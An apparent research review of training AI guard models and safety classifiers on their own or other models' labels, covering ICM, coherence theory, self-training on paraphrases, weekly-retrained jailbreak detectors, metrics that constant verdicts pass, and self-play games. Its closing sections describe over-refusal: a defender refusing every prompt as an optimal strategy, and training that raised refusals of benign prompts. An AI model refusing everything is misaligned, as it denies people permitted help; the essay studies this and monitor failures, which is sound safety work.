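| Choosing the better response in Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% | 68.0% |
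| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested | 79.7% |

For Alpaca, the reference labels came from one crowdworker per item, and the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. ICM's labels were better for training than the single-annotator labels, which are cheap but noisy. They also worked better as examples in a prompt than labels with the same number of errors placed at random. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's errors agree better with how the model understands the task. This agreement helps accuracy but may make the errors harder to notice.

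In a larger test of ICM, the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 comparisons of which response was more helpful, harmless and honest. These labels were used to train a reward model, which scores responses, and the reward model was then used to train an assistant. This assistant scored about the same on average as one trained from human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

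The encouraging safety score measures how well the assistant responds to safety prompts, not how many harmful messages a classifier catches. The judge was another reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus. When the Claude 4 Sonnet reward models were tested directly on a benchmark of comparisons, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM.

ICM can't recover a preference that the model hasn't learned. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to choose the better poem. ICM did no better than random guessing. A safety policy also contains rules that the model hasn't learned. A model may learn in pretraining that bomb instructions are dangerous, but not that a particular bank forbids its chatbot to discuss share prices.

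### A theory of why coherence can help

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, use compression to explain why coherent labels succeed even though they can be wrong. They define coherence as the sum of the labels' log-probabilities, with each label conditional on those before it. ICM conditions each label on all the others, so they treat it as closely related to coherence optimization but not an exact case of it. With the sign reversed and logarithms to base 2, coherence is the number of bits needed to describe the labels to someone who has the pretrained model. Searching for coherent labels therefore favours simple ones, as regularisation does in ordinary training.

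One of their theorems bounds the gap between a label set's accuracy on N randomly chosen items with correct labels and its accuracy on all items. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

√((2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N),

where B is the number of bits. Choosing the labels with the highest measured accuracy minus this bound gives a guarantee about accuracy. Qiu and colleagues argue that the best worst-case guarantee comes from measuring B with the model that best approximates the process that generates the correct answers, and in practice that is a pretrained model.

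Their theory depends on several assumptions:

- The order in which the model sees the labels doesn't affect their joint probability. This is exact for Bayesian inference but only approximate for prompting and fine-tuning, and the size of the error is an open question.
- The pretrained model is close to the process that generates the correct answers.
- Some correct labels are available. For purely unsupervised use, Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture.
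- The search finds a highly coherent set. Their own sampling method can take a long time to do so, and in their experiments pushing too hard for coherence caused it to settle too early on a narrow set of answers.

The guarantee also concerns accuracy, which is a poor measure when harm is rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, a model that has learned only the label frequencies needs about 13 bits to describe "all safe" and about 817 to describe the correct labels. With 1,000 correct labels and δ = 0.05, the bound is 13 percentage points for "all safe" and 91 for the correct labels. Subtracting the bound from accuracy leaves 86% for "all safe" (99 − 13) and 9% for the correct labels (100 − 91), so "all safe" wins. A model that recognises harm would need fewer bits for the correct labels, but they would win only if it needed fewer than about 16. The theory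 therefore gives no reason to expect that coherence alone will protect a rare class.

### From comparisons to single verdicts

A guard model judges one message at a time, but ICM's strongest rule applies to comparisons. Wen and colleagues didn't test ICM on single safety verdicts, so the argument below is an inference from how the rules work.

Suppose a data set includes both "A is more harmful than B" and "B is more harmful than A" for every pair of messages, with no ties. Half the claims are true, however many of the messages are harmful, so giving every claim the same label gets one claim in each pair wrong. By contrast, "A is safe" and "B is safe" can both be true. Labelling every message "safe" creates no contradiction, and can be correct if none of the messages are harmful. Any rule that excludes "all safe" must assume that at least one message is harmful, and that information must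 come from outside the classifier.

This eliminates several substitutes. Requiring paraphrases to get the same verdict doesn't exclude labeling every request safe. Neither does a rule that adding text to a harmful request can't make it safe, because the rule never applies if no request is labeled harmful. Another substitute is to have the classifier label both "this message is safe" and "this message is harmful" as true or false, and allow only one to be true. That excludes answering "true" to every statement, but not giving every message the same verdict, as the table for CCS showed.

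Matched pairs do better. A developer could pair a request for help opening the lock on one's own front door with a request for help opening a neighbour's, and require the model to flag exactly one of them. "All safe" would then break the rule in every pair, but several problems remain:

- The rule doesn't specify which request to flag. With 50 pairs, 2⁵⁰ sets of labels satisfy it, including the one in which every label is wrong. The search has to rely on mutual predictability to choose among them.
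- Labels that flag one request in each pair and nothing in the ordinary traffic also satisfy it.
- If a language model writes the pairs, some will contain two harmful requests or none, and the rule will force a wrong label.
- If a person writes them, that person already knows which request is harmful. Recording the answer adds almost no work and turns the pair into an anchor set, labelled items from an independent source.

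A developer could instead keep the comparisons and train a model to rank messages by harm. But if 1% of messages are harmful, about 98% of random pairs contain two benign messages, so most labels record which of two harmless messages seems worse. A ranking by length would also satisfy the rule perfectly. Even a perfect ranking by harm doesn't determine the threshold for flagging, and a model whose threshold is too high passes everything. The developer needs some messages with known labels to set the threshold.

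### Stress tests with imbalance, distractions and unanswerable questions

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy because the datasets had balanced labels, no feature more prominent than truth, and a definite answer to every question. They built datasets without these advantages and used them to test Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

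Their methods included CCS and related probes. They used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it needs less compute. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels the items, then labels them again with its first labels as examples. They also tried easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on an easy task with correct labels (here, judging which of two numbers is larger) and applies it to a harder one.

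The test closest to a guard model's task used sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences downloaded and ran malware. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of safe sequences in the training data and measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table summarises all the tests.

| Test | Result for most methods | Exception |
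|---|---|---|
| Commands, 99% or 100% safe in training | AUROC of 0.75 or less | Number-comparison probe, 0.87 on the larger model |
| Maths, with a professor's opinion in the prompt | Accuracy down by over 10 points | Some methods fell less |
| Maths, with altered punctuation | Accuracy within 5 points of the original | A few changed more |
| Maths, with altered tense | Accuracy within 2 points of the original | A few changed more |
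| Is this political statement factually correct? | Labels follow political leaning more closely | Ensembles of variance-based probes |
| Is this comment sexually explicit? | Labels follow toxicity about as closely, or more so | Bootstrapped prompting |
| Maths mixed with political opinions | Nearly as confident about the opinions | None |

The number-comparison probe had an advantage with imbalanced data because it never trained on the commands. But it wasn't reliable. On the smaller model, its AUROC was 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced training data.

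Imbalance hurts probes like CCS because it makes harm less prominent in the data they are trained on. Suppose a true statement has the value +1 in some direction of the representation and a false statement has −1. The "Yes" and "No" statements for each message then differ by +2 or −2. If half the messages are harmful, the variance of this difference is 4. If 1% are harmful, it is 0.16, because subtracting the averages removes nearly all of the difference for the safe messages. Harm is then about 25 times less prominent, and the probe can easily find a feature that splits the messages more evenly, such as their topic, instead. If none of the messages are harmful, subtracting the averages removes the difference entirely.

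The results only partly fit this explanation. When every maths solution in the training data was correct, CCS did much worse than with balanced data, as expected. But when every solution was wrong, it did as well as with balanced data or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. The command data were also flawed, because a weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method trained on these sequences could therefore partly separate safe from malicious by authorship.

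The unanswerable questions were political opinions, which have no correct label. To measure whether a method was suitably unsure about them, Canavan and colleagues mixed its scores for maths and politics equally and calculated what share of the total variance came from within the maths scores. A method that is confident only about maths gets close to 100%, and one that treats both alike gets 50%. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but none reached 60% on this measure. A guard model faces a similar problem with borderline messages that its policy doesn't settle. If it labels them confidently, its training data will contain arbitrary verdicts that look as reliable as the rest.

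Canavan and colleagues hoped to get better results by combining CCS with training on an easy labelled task, or by combining many probes, expecting at least one to track truth. Both methods helped in some tests, but neither worked reliably. The researchers also suggest balancing the training data with rough labels from a weaker classifier, though they note that a distracting feature could spoil those labels too.

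These tests are limited evidence about collapse. They didn't include ICM or any fine-tuning. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a classifier that labels everything "safe" can still score well if its underlying scores are in the right order. Canavan and colleagues also used correct labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", so the task would be harder in real use, without those labels.

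Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of this kind can go unnoticed, because unsupervised methods are most useful where nobody can supply the correct labels needed to measure their accuracy. They give the example of a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Such a method could do well on every available benchmark and still fail catastrophically in use. Most guard models have less of a problem, because people can usually tell whether a conversation is harmful and the obstacle is the cost of asking them.

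## Training a guard model on its own safety scores

One way to avoid that cost is to train a guard model on its own scores. The most direct experiment of this kind is *Guarding the Meaning*, in which Cristina Pinneri and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research fine-tuned six open guard models without human labels. They trained each model to give the same score to different wordings of the same response. The models were small and large versions of LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

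They wanted to fix a real problem, which is that guard models can score responses differently when only the phrasing differs. In their opening example, a guard model gives one polite refusal a 98% probability of being safe and another only 41%. Pinneri and Louizos had already reported large differences of this kind in *When Meaning Doesn't Matter*. Before training, between 36% and 75% of the responses that a model confidently called unsafe had at least one paraphrase that the same model called safe.

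### The loss and its three targets

Let pᵢ be the model's probability that paraphrase i is safe, n the number of paraphrases in the set, and p̂ the target for the whole set. The loss is

(1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

The target comes from the model's own scores. If the model gives every text a score of 0.9, the target is also 0.9 and the loss is zero. The same is true for any other constant, so the objective fails the constant-output check.

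Pinneri and Louizos compared three ways of calculating the target: the mean of the scores, the median, and their own "skew-aware" method. The skew-aware method converts the scores to logits and uses the quartiles to check whether a few scores form a long tail on one side. The target is a low score, such as the 25th percentile, if the tail is on the high side, and a high score, such as the 75th percentile, if the tail is on the low side. If there is no clear tail, the target is about the 40th percentile.

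Suppose four paraphrases score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.95. The mean is 0.43 and the median is 0.28. The 0.95 skews the scores upward, so the skew-aware target is about 0.24.

The skew-aware method isn't always cautious, though its full name includes "conservative". With scores of 0.05, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, it sets the target at about 0.76, higher than both the mean and the median. If the lowest-scoring paraphrase is the one that makes the harm obvious, training teaches the model to overlook the harm.

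### A target that moves with the model

In the appendix pseudocode of *Guarding the Meaning*, the model being trained scores each batch and the target is calculated from those scores, so the targets can change during training. The main text is less clear, because it describes calculating a target and then fine-tuning towards it, which could mean that the targets stay fixed. The frozen starting model only helps to select the training data, based on how much its scores vary within each set. The pseudocode doesn't show a stop-gradient.

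This choice can change the verdict in the four-score example. Suppose each training step treats the target as fixed and moves every score towards it at the same speed.

| Target | Value at the start | Final score with a frozen target | Final score with a recalculated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Median | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Skew-aware | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

With the mean, three scores rise while only one falls, so the mean rises after every step. The scores all end up above 0.5, so all four paraphrases count as safe, although the model had classified three of them as unsafe. In a real network, the 0.95 score would fall more slowly than the others rise, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there, and the final score would be even higher.

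### Averaging pushed scores towards "safe"

Pinneri and Louizos used the label-flip rate to measure consistency. This is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict. They calculated it separately for responses that the model scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or less), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 or more). They measured accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers with human safety labels. The table shows averages after training.

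| Models | Target | Flips, confidently unsafe | Flips, ambiguous | Flips, confidently safe | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Mean | N/A | 13.8% | 0% | −0.71% |
| Larger | Median | N/A | 30.6% | 0.03% | −0.60% |
| Larger | Skew-aware | 10.2% | 28.7% | 0.08% | +2.75% |
| Smaller | Mean | N/A | 3.2% | N/A | −1.29% |
| Smaller | Median | 6.7% | 12.0% | 0.05% | −1.46% |
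| Smaller | Skew-aware | 7.3% | 31.7% | 0.44% | +2.36% |

The mean produced the fewest flips among ambiguous responses, but Pinneri and Louizos found that it did this by pushing scores upwards, towards safe. In some models it left no confidently unsafe responses, so the table has no flip rate for that category. Pinneri and Louizos describe such a model as robust only "in a trivial sense", because it has partly collapsed and leans towards calling everything safe.

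The moving mean in the four-score example is one possible explanation for the push, but it can't be the only one. The median doesn't move in that example, yet using it also left some of the larger models with no responses scored as confidently unsafe.

The smaller models trained on the mean also have no flip rate for confidently safe responses. If that again means the group was empty, at least one of these models no longer scored any response as confidently safe, which an upward push can't explain. Its scores would have had to cluster in the middle, closer to a constant score for every response. Pinneri and Louizos don't discuss this.

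The changes in accuracy are percentages of each model's starting accuracy, not percentage points. For example, the larger LLaMA Guard rose from 72.49% to 74.54%, which is 2.05 points, or 2.83% of the starting value. In points, the average gain from the skew-aware target was about 1.8 for the larger models and 1.4 for the smaller ones. One of the six models, the smaller Granite Guardian, lost 0.13 points. The spreads given with the averages reflect differences between models, so they don't show how much the result would vary between repeated runs.

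### Why the flip rate missed the lean

The flip rate compares a model's verdicts only with each other, so a model that calls every response safe has a flip rate of zero, the best possible. The BeaverTails labels come from people and don't change with the model's verdicts, so a bias towards "safe" lowers accuracy whenever it makes the model miss a response it would otherwise have correctly flagged.

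The mix of items in the benchmark also matters. According to *SAFETY-J* (2024), the BeaverTails test set contains 1,733 unsafe and 1,288 safe pairs, so missing harmful items lowers accuracy substantially. In traffic where only 1% of items are unsafe, the same lean toward "safe" verdicts could have raised accuracy, as in the partly collapsed model described at the start.

Grouping responses by confidence makes the flip rate even harder to interpret. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, so it can't change any verdict, or prevent any flip, at a threshold of 0.5. Yet it lowered the larger ShieldGemma's average flip rate from 29.8% to 1.1%, because it moved scores towards the middle and so changed which responses counted as confident.

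The grouping also affects the study's headline result, a 58% reduction in variability. That figure matches the fall in the average flip rate from 36.1% to 14.9%, and the average gives the three groups equal weight regardless of how many responses each contains. When Pinneri and Louizos split the responses only at 0.5, flips became less common in all six models among responses first judged unsafe, but more common in five of the six among responses first judged safe. In the smaller ShieldGemma, for example, the flip rate for responses first judged safe rose from 0.84% to 3.56%. If most responses were first judged safe, the total number of flips may have increased.

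### What the accuracy gain means

Both ShieldGemma models were less accurate on BeaverTails than a classifier that always answers "unsafe", before and after training. That classifier would score 57.4%, and one that always answers "safe" would score 42.6%. The larger ShieldGemma scored 47.7% before training and 49.1% after it, and the smaller one scored 48.0% and 49.1%.

Because the class sizes are known, accuracy and F1 together determine the rest of the confusion table. The calculation below assumes that F1 treats "safe" as the positive class. If "unsafe" were the positive class, the reported scores would imply that the larger ShieldGemma flagged 73% of unsafe responses and 87% of safe ones, which is worse than guessing.

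| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Unsafe responses flagged | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 72.5% → 74.5% | 55% → 61% | 4% → 7% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 80.8% → 82.9% | 74% → 81% | 10% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 47.7% → 49.1% | 10% → 14% | 1% → 3% |
| Always "safe" | 42.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Always "unsafe" | 57.4% | 100% | 100% |

On this reading, ShieldGemma was close to always answering "safe" before any self-training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives it an F1 of 62.4% on the same benchmark. If that figure treats "unsafe" as the positive class, the comparable value from the table is only about 18%. Either the prompt or threshold in the newer study lowered ShieldGemma's score, or the assumption about the positive class is wrong.

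Part of the gap may also come from the benchmark. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that BeaverTails labels the question and answer together, so a harmful question with a safe refusal counts as safe, while many moderation policies would flag the question. A guard model that correctly follows such a policy can lose accuracy on these items.

The three smaller models changed in the same direction, so if the calculation is right, the skew-aware target made all six models flag more responses, both unsafe and safe. The models had been missing a lot of harm, and most BeaverTails items are unsafe, so lowering the threshold for a flag could also have raised accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos argue that the gain shows a change in what the models had learned, because rescaling probabilities can't change any verdict. Their argument rules out temperature scaling, but not a general shift of all scores towards "unsafe".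 Comparing the models at equal false-positive rates would show whether they had become better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones. The extra false alarms would matter far more in ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is benign, than they do on BeaverTails.

### Paraphrases that don't mean the same

The method assumes that every text in a set of paraphrases deserves the same verdict. Qwen 1.5, a language model with 4 billion parameters, both wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the original meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested this judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a rating of at least 4. Pinneri and Louizos report precision above 90% in the main text, but the judge passed that level only when it accepted nothing below 98% confidence. At that threshold, it found 6.5% of the truly similar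 pairs. The appendix describes this confidence filter as optional.

In one published example, the original sentence says in official language that some people must return to their national jurisdictions, and the paraphrase says that they should go back to their own country. Before training, LLaMA Guard 8B gave the original a safety score of 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.02. After training, the scores were 0.19 and 0.06. A reviewer could reasonably find the paraphrase more hostile. If so, training weakened a distinction that the model was right to make.

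The training was also limited to four epochs on paraphrases of texts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated hate-speech dataset. It changed only small matrices added to each network (a technique called LoRA) and left the original weights fixed. The scores leaned towards "safe" even under these conditions, which is a warning sign. No model collapsed completely, but this is weak evidence about what would happen with longer training, or with repeated rounds that each start from the previous round's results.

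### A jailbreak detector retrained every week

Piet, Chow and colleagues did test repeated rounds of self-training in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). Their model detects jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from ten months of 2023 and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month's prompts, using human labels. Each week after that, they used the current detector to label the new prompts, then retrained it on all the data so far.

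At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the self-trained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same as a detector retrained every week on correct labels. A detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%. The table shows true-positive rates for variations on this set-up, at a false-positive rate of 1% and with weekly retraining unless noted.

| Set-up | Never retrained | Own labels | Correct labels |
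|---|---|---|---|
| One month of human labels | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One month, then only the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0% | 97.8% | not tested |
| One week of human labels | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week, retrained monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One month, smaller model (TinyLlama) | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| One month, only a classification layer trained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

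In four of Piet and colleagues' six set-ups, the detector did worse after training on its own labels than it did without this training. Chance could explain these small drops, because they ran each variation only once, and ten runs of the main experiment gave the detector without this training a margin of error of two percentage points. The gap between training on its own labels and training on correct ones is clearer, at two to five points in each of the last four set-ups.

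Choosing the most uncertain half of the items to save money is risky when the detector writes the labels, because those are the items it is most likely to label wrongly. The choice makes sense when people write the labels, since uncertain items seem the most informative.

Several features of this experiment made collapse unlikely. The human labels from the first month stayed in the training data. About one prompt in six was a jailbreak, far more than the 1% in the earlier examples. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, combined with different harmful requests, so new attacks often resembled ones the detector had already been trained on. When Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of automated attack that were not in the data, the detector caught at most 14% of the successful ones.

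The measurements could also have hidden a bias towards "safe" verdicts, because comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate means using correct labels to choose a new threshold for each one. If every score had fallen by the same amount, the true-positive rates in the table would be unchanged, but a detector with a fixed threshold would have missed more attacks.

### Other guard models that use their own verdicts

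Neither study reports complete collapse, and none is reported for any other guard model or monitor described here. But few of these systems were trained repeatedly on only their own verdicts, so the lack of reported collapses is weak evidence that such training is safe.

Most systems keep some outside labels. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025) trains classifiers for harmful prompts and responses on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. It reports that safety-focused paraphrases can work significantly better than translating texts into another language and back. *SafeVision* (2025), a guard model for images, comes closer to a closed loop, since the model helps clean its own training data between rounds of fine-tuning. Qwen3Guard's developers had sibling models label each other's data, but they took the original machine labels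 from a vote of larger Qwen models. Checked against human labels, the vote had an F1 above 0.9.

*Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (2025) refines a language model's own labels over several rounds, and safety is one of its test tasks. The method uses an estimate of how common the positive class is. Taking that estimate from the model's own verdicts would risk the same runaway as in Davisson and Schwartz's receiver.

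Some systems store past attacks instead of changing the model's weights. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) checks prompts with one component and responses with another. When the response checker catches a jailbreak that the prompt checker missed, the prompt becomes a candidate for the stored examples. This feedback adds only attacks, so it is more likely to increase false alarms than to cause a drift towards "always safe". But it can't add an attack that both components miss. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a production guard that learns from its traffic with some human confirmation, makes the same criticism of Lattice, which relies on an external classifier to find gaps in its guard model and so never learns about attacks that the classifier also misses.

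Two recent designs avoid the weaknesses of training on paraphrase agreement alone. *UniGuard* (2026) also trains a guard model to treat different versions of a case alike, but every version has a safety label. Its loss pulls together the representations of versions with the same case and label, and pushes apart those that differ in either. The loss therefore penalizes a model that gives every input the same representation, and the classifier learns from the labels which cases to flag.

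*Persona Guardrail* (2026) evaluates its guardrail by having a stronger model judge unlabelled production examples without seeing the guardrail's verdicts. Independent reviewers then decide the cases where the two disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, before any of these cases count towards the reported results. Reviewing the sample of agreements can reveal attacks that both models missed.

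## Testing a classifier for trivial verdicts before release

Before releasing a guard model trained on model-written labels, a developer needs to check that it can still tell harmful conversations from benign ones. Many scores from the training run can't show this, because a model that gives every input the same verdict does as well on them as a good detector. A better test needs a modest number of items labeled by neither the model nor its teacher.

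### Scores that a constant verdict passes

The table shows how the two constant verdicts score on the 10,000 conversations from the earlier example, 100 of them harmful.

| Measure | Always "safe" | Always "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on labels the model has just written | 0 if certain | 0 if certain |
| Mean confidence | Up to 100% | Up to 100% |
| Verdicts that change with the wording | 0% | 0% |
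| Agreement with its own labels | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 99% | 1% |
| True-positive rate (harmful items only) | 0% | 100% |
| False-positive rate (benign items only) | 0% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa against correct labels | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC, if every score is the same | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first four measures need no outside labels, so they take almost no effort to run, but a classifier that always gives the same verdict can get the best possible result on all of them. Accuracy needs outside labels, and a classifier can still score well on it by always answering "safe" when harm is rare, or "harmful" when most test items are harmful.

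Many jailbreak benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that labels everything harmful gets a perfect score on them. A classifier that labels everything benign likewise gets a perfect score on a false-alarm test that contains only benign requests. Developers can catch both failures by running both tests on the same model with the same threshold. If they use a low threshold for the harmful requests and a high one for the benign requests, even a poor classifier can score well on both tests.

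Balanced accuracy, Cohen's kappa and AUROC fall to the level of guessing when computed from constant verdicts. Kappa is (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the observed agreement between two sets of verdicts and c is the agreement expected if each set kept its share of flags but placed them at random. But AUROC computed from scores measures only how the classifier ranks items. A classifier that scores every harmful item 0.30 and every benign item 0.10 gets a perfect AUROC of 1, yet flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5. A developer should therefore also count how many items receive each verdict at the threshold planned for release.

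### Four cases in which a good score hid a problem

None of these four cases involves self-labelling. They show how easily a reassuring score can accompany weak or lost detection, whatever the cause.

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, trained a reasoning model to resist jailbreaks and collected its responses to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Llama Guard labelled 62 of the responses unsafe. A second judge, based on a DeepSeek model, agreed with Llama Guard on 361 of the 400 responses, but both labelled 325 of those safe. The table compares the second judge with a hypothetical judge that always answers "safe". The kappa values and the last column are calculated from the published counts.

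| Compared with Llama Guard | Second judge | Always "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 90.25% | 84.5% |
| Confirmed "unsafe" labels, out of 62 | 36 (58%) | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0 |

An agreement of 90% is only 5.5 percentage points above 84.5%. Most of the disagreement is about the unsafe responses, which a safety test is meant to count. The audit can't show which judge was right, because neither set of labels came from people.

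The same audit contains a second example. For 252 requests, Llama Guard had labeled the original model's response unsafe and the retrained model's response safe. The second judge also labeled the retrained model's response safe in 246 of these cases (97.6%), which Shen and colleagues cite as independent support for their result. A judge that always answers "safe" would have reached 100%. The second judge agreed with both of Llama Guard's labels in only 146 cases (57.9%), while the constant judge would have done so in none. Based on a manual check, Shen and colleagues think the second judge has a higher threshold for calling a response unsafe. They may well be right, but then the size of the improvement depends on the judge.

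Testing a model against its teacher's labels can similarly overstate its performance. In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find car features, such as heated seats, in advertisements, using only labels from a larger model. The small model's F1 was 68.4% against the larger model's labels and 55.2% against human labels.

The student's errors account for only part of the 13.2-point gap. The two tests used different advertisements, although differences in how common the features were explain almost none of the gap. Ventirozos and colleagues also examined 60 disagreements between the student and the human labels, and traced about a third to features that the annotators had missed or matched wrongly.

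Accuracy would have hidden the student's weakness almost completely. The student was 94.5% accurate on the human-labelled advertisements, with 1,713 errors in 31,110 decisions, but always answering that the feature isn't mentioned would have been 92.8% accurate.

Confidence is also an unreliable guide. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied toxicity classifiers that read embeddings, a language model's representations of texts. The study added artificial disturbances to the embeddings to imitate an update of the language model, without changing the classifier. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, the level of guessing, but mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Confidence was above 0.8 for 72% of the wrong verdicts. Confidence depends only on a logit's distance from zero, and the disturbance moves many logits to the wrong side of zero without reducing that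 distance.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that detecting this failure requires labelled test data at every update of the underlying model. Their advice is sound, but the experiment gives little evidence of how often real updates cause such damage. Their formula for random drift, as written, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of some 900 coordinates of an embedding of length 1. That would turn the embedding by about 30 degrees, whereas they describe a turn of about one degree.

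Ordinary fine-tuning caused the most complete failure. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 general instructions, none chosen to be harmful. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to sort its outputs into refusals, compliance and ambiguous text. Before fine-tuning, Granite Guardian refused 85% of the prompts. Afterwards it refused none, and all its outputs were ambiguous. WildGuard's refusals fell from 35% to 5%. Internal measures of how well Llama Guard separated harmful from benign prompts also got worse, but much less than Granite Guardian's.

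In Granite Guardian's last layer, the distance between the average harmful and the average benign representation fell to zero. This is consistent with the model representing every prompt the same way, though a numerical fault during training could also cause it. Twenty prompts are enough to establish a change this large. But all 20 were harmful, so a guard model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on this part of the test.

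A guard model that never gives a clear verdict can behave as "always safe" in one product and "always harmful" in another, depending on the software around it. Software that blocks a prompt only after an explicit "harmful" lets every prompt through, while software that blocks whenever it can't read the verdict lets none through. A release test should therefore use the product's own software and count unreadable outputs separately.

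### Warning signs that need no labels

A developer might hope to detect collapse without labels by watching for an internal sign of it. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained language models repeatedly on their own text and, at each generation, measured the entropy of their predictions on a fixed set of texts. In all five runs, signs of narrowing, mainly entropy falling below half its starting value, appeared before perplexity on separate validation text rose to five times its lowest value. The median lead was two generations.

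That lead depends partly on waiting for a fivefold rise in perplexity. In a further run with GPT-2, entropy first fell below half at generation 4, when perplexity had already climbed from 23.0 to 50.1, so anyone watching perplexity would have noticed the problem. In another run, which mixed in 10% real text, the entropy rule would have raised a false alarm, because entropy dropped just below half while perplexity stayed between 27.8 and 34.0, close to its starting value of 30.9.

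A sudden change in the spread of a classifier's scores on a fixed set of inputs is a good reason to look more closely. The change is hard to interpret, though, because successful entropy minimisation also makes predictions more certain, so the developer still needs labels to find out whether the verdicts are right.

### Why refusing everything can be the best strategy

A test without benign items can't detect a model that blocks everything. If the score from such a test becomes the training objective, blocking everything becomes an optimal strategy. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a game between two language models, an attacker and a defender.

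The attacker has a harmful aim and sends a series of prompts, and the defender answers or refuses each one. The defender's payoff is −1 if the conversation as a whole turns out harmful and 0 if it doesn't, while the attacker gets the opposite. The proof assumes that a conversation in which the defender refuses every prompt is never harmful. It then takes three steps:

1. A defender that refuses everything gets 0 against every attacker.
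2. No defender can ever get more than 0, so no strategy has a better worst case.
3. The attacker also gets 0 whatever it sends. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two are in a Nash equilibrium.

A defender that recognises every attack and answers all other requests helpfully would get 0, the same as one that refuses everything, because the game includes no benign requests. Training could lead to either, but refusing everything is much easier to learn. Similarly, a guard model scored only on harmful prompts could learn to flag every prompt.

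The proof extends a result in *Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play*, an earlier paper by La Malfa and others, to multi-turn conversations. Both papers build on *self-play* training, in which the attacker and defender improve by playing against each other. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) gives the original argument for self-play training. Its reward model scores each response from −1 to 1, and a plain refusal gets 0 because it is safe but of low quality. The paper proves that at equilibrium the defender's response to any prompt scores at least 0, which counts as safe. If some response scored below 0, the attacker could keep sending the prompt that produced it, and the defender would then do better by refusing.

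In this version a helpful answer can score above 0, so refusing everything isn't always the best strategy. But the attacker chooses prompts to lower the score. If it finds one harmful request to which no response scores better than a refusal, it can send only that request, and a defender that always refuses then scores as well as any other. So a guarantee of safety at equilibrium doesn't ensure that the defender is useful.

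One remedy is to include benign requests in the score. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the defender on batches that are half adversarial and half benign, and weights safety and helpfulness equally, so a defender that refuses everything loses the reward for helpfulness. This works best as prevention, because the reward can't correct a defender that already refuses every time. As with majority-vote rewards, when all the responses earn the same reward, the reward doesn't change the model. Only a separate penalty for drifting from a reference model could still correct it.

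La Malfa and colleagues propose a stricter goal: the defender should be as helpful as possible on benign requests while allowing no harmful conversations. They report refusals of benign prompts alongside the attack success rate, which lets readers check for indiscriminate refusals. On the WildJailbreak benchmark, training lowered the attack success rate against Gemma from 42.1% to 36.2%, but refusals of benign prompts rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. If Gemma had refused that many more conversations at random, attack success would have fallen to about 37.7%, so most of the improvement could have come from indiscriminate refusals.

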